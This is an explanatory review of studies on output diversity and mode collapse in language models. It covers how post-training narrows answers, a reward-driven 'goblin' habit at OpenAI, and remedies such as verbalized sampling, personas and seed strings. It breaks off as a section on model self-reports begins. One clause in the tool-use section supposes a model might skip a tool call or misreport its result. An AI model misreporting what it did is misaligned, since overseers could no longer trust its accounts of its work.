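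Descriptions are more accurate than samples, but a distance of 0.22 still means that 22 of every 100 answers are assigned to the wrong options. Meister and colleagues also had people guess how various groups would answer. On the two datasets where they made this comparison, the human guesses were off by 0.250 and GPT-4's percentages by 0.204. The researchers point out that people are poor at predicting the opinions of those they disagree with, so human guesses are an easy standard to beat.

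The model may also have seen some of the results in training, since Pew publishes its surveys. But that can't explain everything, because Meister and colleagues collected one of the two datasets in the human comparison, a set of opinions about 235 books, for their study.

Descriptions seem to be more accurate than simulated respondents even on questions the model knows less well. Jang and colleagues checked the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, a choice that put the descriptions at a disadvantage. The simulated respondents still did worse, with a distance of 0.49 compared with 0.34 for the descriptions.

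In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 coin flips and asked whether they came from a coin with a particular bias. Llama was usually right when a computer program had generated the flips, which requires more than repeating a number from the prompt. When Llama had generated the flips itself, it often failed to recognise the coin it had been asked to simulate, because the flips didn't match that coin.

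Xiao and colleagues also found that the prompt's wording affects how closely a model's flips match the target. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama's flips missed the target by 0.25 on average and contained too many 1s. When it gave the probabilities of both 1 and 0, in the better of two orders, the average error fell to 0.12. The best wording differed from model to model, and no wording removed the bias. Longer reasoning helped Llama slightly but had no consistent effect on two other models.

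It is fair to say that a model "knows" a distribution if this means that it can roughly estimate the distribution or recognise it from data. But the model may not assign the right probabilities when it picks an answer. GPT-4o does not, as its logits show.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five newer models from different developers. The last two columns give the distance from the target over 200 separate calls.

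| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Fair coin | 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 used 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from a perfect random source. GPT-5.4 still missed three of the five targets by more than 0.20, but the claim in the paper's title that such models "cannot" sample is too strong for GPT-5.4. The five newer models missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target. When the models wrote lists of 20 instead, they never missed by more than 0.05.

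Models differ in which answers they give most often, and *FLIPS* (2026) uses their attempts at random sequences to tell them apart. It also cites research showing that people can be identified by how their "random" numbers depart from randomness.

Tests on other models from 2026 found large errors too. Guo and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for random numbers between 0 and 1. Its errors were about as large as if it had answered 0.72 every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax-M2.5 and two Qwen3.5 models did better but were still far off.

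Gu and colleagues tested three Gemini models on a task with a practical reason for random choice. The prompt put the model in charge of security for four servers, A to D, and told it to inspect one. Each server was to be equally likely, so that an attacker who studied the pattern could not exploit it. If the choices were even, an attacker who always targeted the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Given the models' actual choices over 1,024 calls, that attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected B or C in more than 99% of calls. The prompt explained why the choice should be random, so the models probably did not misunderstand the request.

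None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so GPT-5.4's better results could be an exception or the start of a trend.

The same thing happens in prose as with numbers and letters. Zhao and colleagues had six models write short descriptions of a person in a coat, for use with an image generator. Each description came from a separate call, and the prompt asked for seven coat colours in equal proportions. Llama 3.3 70B made 96% of the coats green. GPT-4o made 54% green and almost none blue. All six models also made the people too similar in height, with a standard deviation of 1 to 6 cm instead of the 10 cm the prompt specified.

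A user who wants a different opening in every new chat is giving the model a harder version of this task, because the prompt doesn't list the acceptable openings. The model would have to spread its probability over many of them. Some models come closer to this before post-training. Gu and colleagues found that the base versions of two small models spread their probability over the digits 0 to 9 far more evenly than the post-trained versions did.

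## Where do the recurring patterns come from?

A model can pick up a habit from its pretraining text or from any stage of post-training. To tell these apart, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such copies of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open models. The most useful are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases their training data and a copy saved after each stage.

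### Before and after post-training

Jang and colleagues tested how well the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models could match five stated distributions. The average distance from the target was larger after instruction tuning, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models also sampled poorly, and all three missed both of the uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. But post-training didn't make every target harder to match, since Llama missed the 70/30 split by 0.15 before it and by only 0.02 afterwards.

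For OLMo 2, the researchers could measure the distance after each stage:

| Version of OLMo 2 | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures show when the distance grew, but not what preference training alone would do to a base model.

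Extra training alone does not seem to have this effect. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the same base model on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540.

Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of post-training directly. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, then added different fractions of that difference to the base model.

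| Share of the weight change added | OLMo 2, instruction tuning only | Qwen2.5 7B, all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the difference must come from the weights. Sampling got even worse at 125% of the weight change from post-training, which is further than the developers had taken the models. This is strong evidence that post-training damages sampling in these two models. But the weight change combines everything the models learned in post-training, so the experiment can't identify which part causes the damage.

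### Narrow and varied examples

The recurring patterns might come from the training method or from the training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. The Think version first learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models. The Instruct version started from the model that this first stage produced, then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

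The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
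| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Instruct began with Think's 62% loss of diversity, so its second round of instruction tuning restored some of what was lost. The first round had reduced diversity using the same method, and the most obvious difference between the two rounds is the range of examples.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion by training four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers, and training made them less varied. Training on examples therefore moves a model's diversity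 towards that of the examples, whether that means raising or lowering it.

Losing some of this diversity doesn't hurt the user, because a base model that gives many different wrong answers to a sum also counts as diverse. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on a set of short programming tasks and 83% on a test of following explicit instructions. RL-Zero's diversity also came with less improvement in quality. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for those of Think and Instruct.

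### Do raters prefer familiar text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the repetition to preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like and trust text more when it is familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate a model's responses share this tendency, they will favour the more typical of two equally good ones.

Zhang and colleagues express this as a reward for each response y. Leaving out a noise term, it is:

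r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

Here q(y) is the response's real quality, p(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Preference training looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the base model, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward into this expression turns the α term into an extra power of p(y):

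new probability ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the base model's distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which works like lowering the temperature.

Suppose a base model tells four equally good coffee jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and α is twice β. The power is then 3. Cubing the four shares and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. If α were zero, the shares would not change.

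To check whether α is above zero, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Responses with a higher probability under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

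The ratings show a clear pattern, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A well-organised explanation may be both more helpful and more probable than a muddled one, and this method would count a preference for it as a preference for familiar text. We also can't use the estimates to predict the amount of sharpening, because they use the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

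Raters' preferences also can't directly explain losses that occur before preference training. Think had already lost 62% of its diversity by then. Mistral's developers describe a process without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet the model's sampling got much worse. Raters' preferences could still affect these models indirectly if the example answers come from models that have been through preference training themselves.

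The lighthouse stories fit this theory only partly. Hamilton and Mimno identified 11 names, jobs and places that dominate current models' stories, and at least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. They searched OLMo 3's training data for these words. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 4 times per million in the pre-training fiction and 53 times per million in the post-training stories. If preference training only sharpened what the base model had learned from the web, we would expect it to favour more ordinary names.

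The 11 words do become more common in the later training data. At least one appears in 3.0% of the stories for instruction tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories for preference training and 10.9% of the stories for reinforcement learning. These shares are still small, but a small share can become a large one if each alternative has a much smaller share. Suppose one name has a share of 1% and 990 others have 0.1% each. Cubing the shares, as with the jokes, raises the first name to about 50%.

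We don't know whether this happened, because preference training depends on how accepted responses differ from rejected ones, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted ones. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and so towards safe subjects like lighthouse keepers. They left this for future work.

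### How a reward produced goblins

Developers rarely explain in public where a model's habits come from, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one to a specific reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the rise didn't seem alarming at first. The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4.

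At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. One option, "Nerdy", came with a hidden instruction to use playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

The playful instruction explained only part of this, so OpenAI examined outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that contained neither. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

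OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. As training went on, however, creature words also became more common in samples without the instruction, and by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's instruction tuning, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Reusing outputs in this way creates a loop, because a model trained on text that mentions goblins will mention them more often, and some of that new text can end up in the next set of examples.

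OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

The audit makes the reward a very likely cause, although OpenAI doesn't report training a model without that reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. How much the reused examples contributed is less clear, since GPT-5.5 may have trained with both the examples and the reward. The case also shows how a habit can grow while every individual score looks reasonable, because mentioning a goblin may improve a playful answer regardless of how many other answers already mention one.

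### Do em dashes come from markdown?

Freeburg traces em dashes to the text that base models learn from. Much of the well-organised text on the web comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where people write in markdown, which uses hyphens to mark list items and section breaks. Freeburg argues that models learn from this to treat all dashes as boundaries between ideas, and so use em dashes in prose. Post-training then strengthens or weakens this tendency, depending on the developer.

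The em dash is not a markdown symbol, so this theory requires models to generalise from one kind of dash to another. Freeburg also discusses two other explanations. Sean Goedecke has proposed that the habit comes from digitised nineteenth-century books, which used many em dashes. Alternatively, raters may reward em dashes because they make prose sound educated. All three explanations could be partly true.

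Llama is a problem for each of these explanations. Freeburg had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write about ten essay topics. The base model used 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned model used none in 9,241 words. The base model's rate is far below the average of 3.23 in Freeburg's human essays, though Freeburg takes its four dashes as a sign of a latent tendency that Meta's post-training removed. If markdown or old books made base models especially prone to em dashes, this one should use more of them than people do. And if raters generally reward em dashes, post-training should have increased the rate.

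This evidence consists of four dashes from one small model, and the base models behind GPT-4.1 and Claude may behave differently. Freeburg admits that the markdown theory is hard to refute, because it can explain both a high dash rate (post-training amplified the habit) and a low one (post-training suppressed it). A proper test would need a model trained on text with very little markdown.

### Flatter fiction

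Post-training also changes how stories develop. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave four versions of OLMo 32B the openings of 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and compared the models' continuations with the original ones. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Human | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
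| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

"Unevenness" measures whether a story's topic shifts at a constant pace or mixes small steps with sudden jumps. The final model's continuations were more even, calmer and more alike in style than the human ones.

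The base model's stories also differed from human fiction, with too much conflict and far too wide a range of styles. Post-training then overcorrected. Li and colleagues say that the final model was further from the human level than the base model on all three emotional measures. But in percentage points, their figures show that it was closer on conflict and surprise and equally far on neutral sentences.

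One model will naturally seem uniform next to hundreds of human authors, so Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that each version of the model wrote for the same opening. Stylistic variance among these continuations fell to 83% of the base model's after instruction tuning and to about 40% after preference training. The first drop may be partly due to the prompt, because the base model received only the story while the later versions also received a chat-style instruction. The second drop doesn't have this problem, which makes it some of the better evidence that preference training reduces stylistic variation. But Li and colleagues describe their findings as "geometry, not yet mechanism", since they did not vary the preference data or the rewards to find out what caused the change.

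Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, looked inside the models for the source of these patterns. They first had base and post-trained versions continue the same human passages. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained versions' continuations and 9.2% of the base versions'. The base and post-trained versions again received prompts in different formats, but when three pairs of models received identical prompts, the gap was still 31 to 90 percentage points.

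Anand and colleagues linked much of this style to a single direction in the internal activations of most of the models. Removing that direction tended to make the writing plainer and more direct without changing the topic, though sometimes less fluent. Removing random directions had little effect. But the method barely worked on OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, so a single direction doesn't capture the assistant-like style in every model.

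### A study that found no worsening

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) studied 17 models and concluded that preference training does not make AI-like style worse. The study counted 24 features, such as headings, em dashes and the phrase "in conclusion", and divided each model's rate by the rate in a large sample of human text. This conclusion is based on four pairs of models. The table shows the average ratio for each, where 1 would match the human sample.

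| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs. The test was too weak to rule out a large effect, partly because a single feature can dominate the average. The post-trained OLMo used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human sample, which accounts for more than four-fifths of its score. Only the two Llama pairs isolate models with preference training, according to Mahapatra, and their scores moved in opposite directions.

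The study also differed from the others in comparing average rates, which can reveal a shift but not a loss of variation. Suppose a base model puts ten headings in half of its essays and none in the rest, while the post-trained version puts five in every essay. Both average five headings per essay, so comparing averages would miss the lost variation.

The prompts matter too, because all 15 asked for expository essays, on subjects such as remote work and climate change, while the human sample contained many kinds of text. Essays have more headings and concluding phrases than most other writing, so even a model that imitated human essays perfectly would appear to overuse them. Mahapatra calls this "context shift" and considers it the main source of AI-like style. It could well explain why the base models already scored so high, but not the differences that Li and colleagues and Anand and colleagues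 found, because their base and post-trained models continued the same human passages.

Mahapatra's results show that some familiar habits exist before post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B overused "delve into" more than any other model, at about 178 times the human rate. One possible reason is that recent web text includes writing by chatbots, but the study did not test this.

Different measures of spread can even move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues had models write stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

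## Which methods do increase variation?

Raising the temperature adds little usable variety, and telling the model to be different doesn't add much more. To get more variety, a user can instead ask the model for several candidates and choose one at random, change the prompt between calls, or give the model a random number. Researchers have also altered the network's activations and logits, but this mostly changes the typical output without widening the range of outputs.

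### Asking for several answers and drawing one

Zhang and colleagues, who trace much of the repetition to raters' taste for familiar text, also propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then draws one of them. For the café example, a prompt modelled on theirs would be:

> Generate five possible names for a café, each with a numeric probability. Sample at random from the full distribution.

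If the model returns five names with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the user can draw a random number from 1 to 100 and take the first name for 1 to 30, the second for 31 to 55, and so on. The draw should happen outside the model, since a model that chooses among its own names may well favour the same one each time. Users who want more unusual names can ask only for answers with a probability below 0.10. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering this threshold increased the variety.

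Zhang and colleagues argue that a post-trained model asked for a distribution still gives the most typical response, but that this response is itself varied. When asked to name a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead gave probabilities for the states, its average probabilities over ten trials closely followed how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

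Verbalized sampling raised the diversity of poems, stories and jokes, measured with embeddings, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. The researchers collected 30 responses per prompt in six calls, each returning a list of five. Only 60 of the 435 pairs of responses come from the same list, so avoiding repeats within a list is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

They also had people rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

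| Task | One answer per call | Five answers per call | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for 93% of the improvement. For poems and stories, most of it comes from adding the probabilities.

The probabilities don't reliably help when the task is to list as many correct answers as possible. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions that have many answers. With lists of up to 100 answers, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%.

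Verbalized sampling made the writing somewhat worse, especially in smaller models. Larger models did better when they reasoned first or produced the answers over several turns. The method also requires the model to write five stories when the user needs only one, and the extra text matters more for a long report than for a café name.

### Changing the prompt between calls

Varying the prompt can add spread even if each prompt has only one likely answer. Suppose a model always suggests "The Anchor" when it answers as a sailor and "Fern & Bean" when it answers as a botanist. Someone who picks one of these roles at random for each chat will get an even mix of the two names. Each role produces a shift, and the random choice between roles produces the spread. For anything we can measure with a number, such as length, the arithmetic is:

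total variance = average variance within a role + variance between the roles' averages

The second term grows as the roles' typical answers move further apart. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, therefore searched for short descriptions of people, or personas, that differ as much as possible. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the most unusual personas and kept new ones that were far from the rest in an embedding space. From the enlarged pool, they chose a small set of personas that were all far from one another. They then had Gemma 4 31B adopt these personas and suggest uses for everyday objects, such as a tin can.

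These personas increased response diversity by 78.8% over the plain request, while personas picked at random from an existing collection increased it by only 8.7%. The diversity score measures how large a region the answers occupy in an embedding space, so a few odd answers can raise it a lot. The number of distinct categories, which is easier to interpret, rose from about 7 to about 11 for every 25 suggestions. Usefulness fell by 5.1%, and 98.5% of the answers were valid.

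However, the plain request is an easy baseline to beat. Moon and colleagues also tested a prompt written to encourage creativity. Adding the personas to that prompt raised its diversity score by 18.6% to 6.11, so the prompt alone must have scored about 5.15, compared with 2.53 for the personas alone and 1.42 for the plain request. But the creativity prompt lowered quality more than the personas did. With the personas added, its answers scored 3.38 for usefulness, compared with 4.08 for the personas alone and 4.30 for the plain request.

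A model can also invent its own persona before answering. In *Beyond the Hivemind*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this with five small open models, using a new persona for each answer. The researchers also discarded unlikely tokens at the normal temperature, then sampled from the rest at a temperature of 4 or more. Together, the two methods reduced the average similarity between answers from about 0.85 to 0.65, and neither alone brought it below 0.7. An AI judge gave answers sampled at a temperature of 4 an average coherence score above 7.5 out of 10. The personas differed from each other more than the answers did, so some of their variety did not carry over to the answers.

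Changing the order of a survey's options can vary a model's answers. When Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, it favoured "up". After they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right". Shuffling the options between calls keeps the model's preference for certain positions from always favouring the same answer.

Jang and colleagues used this idea to improve their simulated survey respondents. For each respondent, a program picked one of four option orders, one of three ways to phrase the question and one of three places to put the respondent's description. This cut the average distance from the real survey results by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, with the same number of calls. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the prompt's opening had almost no effect.

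GPT-4o's original answers were so concentrated that almost any added variety would have reduced the error, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the new variety reflected real differences between people. The correlation between the simulated and actual gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, which random noise would not explain. But the shuffled respondents were still much less accurate than a single request for the percentages, which had an error of 0.22.

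Rewording also helps when there are no options to shuffle. On five open-ended survey tasks, it raised the entropy of four small models' answers by an average of 0.98 nats, equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many equally common answers.

### Bringing in a random number

If the options and their probabilities are known, a program can make the choice. Some chatbots can call such a program as a tool. The model specifies the probabilities, the program draws an answer, and the model continues from the result. In a test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote out percentages and a program drew from them. The results missed the target by no more than would be expected by chance. Because the researchers ran the program, the test doesn't show how often a model would skip the tool call or misreport its result.

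Another approach is to put a random string, called a seed, in the prompt. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt that supplies such a string and tells the model to use all of it when making choices. A new string in each call makes each prompt different, and the model can also calculate an answer from the string.

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, had the model write the string itself. Suppose it writes "k7#" and has to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Computers store these characters as the numbers 107, 55 and 35, which add to 197. Dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 97. If remainders from 0 to 69 mean A and 70 to 99 mean B, the answer is B. The models worked out calculations like this for themselves, usually with longer strings.

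Misaki and Akiba asked models to simulate a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, with 100 calls per run. Their method reduced GPT-4o's distance from the target from 0.30 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.30 to 0.06. A perfect random source would average a distance of about 0.04 over 100 draws.

This may seem surprising, given how badly models produce random strings and numbers. But a long string involves many token draws, and adding up the characters combines whatever randomness each draw contains. For a choice between two options, suppose each character's code is odd 75% of the time, a distance of d = 0.25 from an even split. If the characters are independent, the distance for the sum of n characters is

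½ × (2d)ⁿ

With 20 characters, this is less than one in a million. In practice, the characters are not fully independent, and a model that always begins with the same eight characters gains nothing from them. The method also fails if the model uses only the first character, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong.

In tests with 2 to 64 options, DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the target distribution when it wrote its own string. A random string from an outside source also helped, but less so when the target was uneven. Misaki and Akiba suggest that the model writes strings that are easier for it to work with. They also tried 50 rewordings of the prompt with shuffled options, which worked well when all options were meant to be equally likely but less well when one was meant to be more common. Shuffling can cancel the model's preference for certain positions,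 but it can't make the model choose one option half the time.

The random string also helped with open-ended requests, such as inventing names. The researchers collected eight answers per question from DeepSeek-R1 and counted how many were meaningfully different. The utility score in the table reflects the answers' value to the user.

| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
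| Asking for a different answer each time | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Rewording the prompt | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Writing a random string first | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The string increased variety the most, but raising the temperature produced more than half of that increase and scored slightly higher on utility. For creative requests, the model often wrote a template and used the string to fill in several parts separately. This can vary more of the answer than picking one item from a list of ideas.

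Developers can also train a model to respond to such signals. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special tokens that each prompt a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026), which also relies on training, argues that earlier methods rarely let users produce diversity on demand.

### Steering the network from inside

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on. To find one for pessimism, researchers run the same requests with and without an instruction to be pessimistic, subtract the activations without the instruction from those with it, and average the differences. They can then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes.

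Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, computed such directions from 10,000 requests and built them into the model's weights. For each matrix W that writes into the activations, the edit is:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

Here r is the style direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. The term r rᵀ W is the part of the matrix's output that already lies along r, so the edit multiplies that part by 1 + α. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, which slightly more than double that part. Changing the plus sign to a minus weakens the style.

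Xu and Sheng compared this with an ordinary style instruction in Llama 3 8B, using GPT-4 as the judge. The unedited model scored 7.89 out of 10 for quality.

| Method | Style followed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, one style | 99% | 7.62 |
| Edited weights, one style | 95% | 7.13 |
| Instruction, mixed styles | 75% | 7.55 |
| Edited weights, pessimistic and poetic | 95% | 7.36 |
| Edited weights, emoji and poetic | 92% | 7.12 |

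The paper says the edit achieves "substantially higher style adherence" than instructions, but its figures support this only for mixed styles. For a single style, the instruction worked slightly better and reduced quality less. The edit also lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 59.1 to 55.6, and it couldn't produce a detailed character such as a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids.

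The same edit applies to every answer, so it shifts them all rather than adding variation between them. Choosing a different vector at random for each call could add variation, as a set of personas does, but Xu and Sheng did not test this.

Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, wrote better instructions by using a style representation, an embedding like LUAR's that places texts by the same author close together. They generated 1.8 million answers using style instructions built from 1,010 features, such as short words or repeated sentence openings. They then trained a decoder on these pairs of instructions and answers to turn a text's style representation into an instruction that any chatbot can follow.

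To test the method, Kim and Jurgens decoded an instruction from one text and had a model follow it when answering a different question. The answer was closer in style to the original text than when a model was shown the text and asked to imitate it. The improvement was 12.9% for texts by models and 26.1% for texts by people. Two other style measures showed the same trend, so the result doesn't depend on the measure the decoder reads. The method is useful for someone who wants a model to write like them, but it is also a shift in style. Kim and Jurgens scored only style, so we don't know how the instructions affect the quality of the answers.

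A cruder method adjusts the logits directly. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, counted which tokens follow which in *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts. While TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, was writing, a program changed the logits according to these counts:

new logit = old logit + λ Σ wₙ log Pₙ

Pₙ is the token's probability according to sequences of length n, wₙ is the weight given to that length, and λ sets the overall strength. Ahmed scored the results by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, where lower is better. At λ = 0.1, the text fitted *Don Quixote* 24.7% better and became more predictable to TinyLlama. No setting improved the fit for headlines or abstracts. At high strengths the text became incoherent or fell into loops, and its perplexity under TinyLlama rose from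 43 to more than 1,500 for *Don Quixote* and 25,000 for headlines. Simply asking for the style of Cervantes improved the fit by 76.7%.

The formula may explain the failure. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the formula can only lower a token's score, and the program changes only tokens that appear in its tables. A token that follows the current words 1% of the time in the three-token counts loses 2.8 nats at full strength, while a token that never follows them loses nothing. If the code matches the formula, it pushes the model away from the target author's vocabulary. Ahmed's results fit this, since the share of generated tokens that were common in the headlines fell from 83% to 45% as the strength increased. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against word-sequence statistics in general.

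### Why more variety can still fall short of the human range

A large percentage gain may only reflect a low starting point. Zhang and colleagues found that poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 had a diversity score of 10.8% when the model was asked for them directly after preference training. Verbalized sampling raised the score by 182.6%, to about 30%, which is still a third below the base model's 45.4%. Even the base model's score doesn't measure how much poems by different people would vary.

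The score may also rise because answers differ in ways that readers don't care about, such as new names in the same plot, or because some answers are incoherent. Moon and colleagues measured distinct categories as well as distances, which helps, but they had no human answers to the same tasks for comparison.

These methods also depend on what the model can already produce. Jang and colleagues point out that shuffling can only redistribute answers the model could already give. If a thousand users all choose from the same five personas, each user may see more variety, but their answers will still fall into similar groups, with far fewer points of view than a thousand human writers would bring.

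Matching people also means giving each response about as often as they do, so too much variety can be as wrong as too little. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to Save the Children. With verbalized sampling, the donation amounts came closer to those of real participants than with direct prompting, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model trained on the real conversations. The simulated donors still wrote in more complex language than the real ones.

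A fair test for fiction would repeat the three-story comparisons described earlier, using stories produced by verbalized sampling or persona sets. If these methods match the range of human writing, a model's story should be no more similar to another model's story than to a person's.

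## Do models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour?

Measuring a model's habits requires collecting many outputs and counting or rating what is in them. Asking the model takes much less work. A user who needs short summaries can ask a chatbot whether it tends to ramble, and it will give a fluent and fairly predictable answer.

Several research teams have compared models' self-reports with the models' behaviour. Some self-reports are more accurate than chance, but most reveal little about the particular model that gives them.

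### A questionnaire for 25 models

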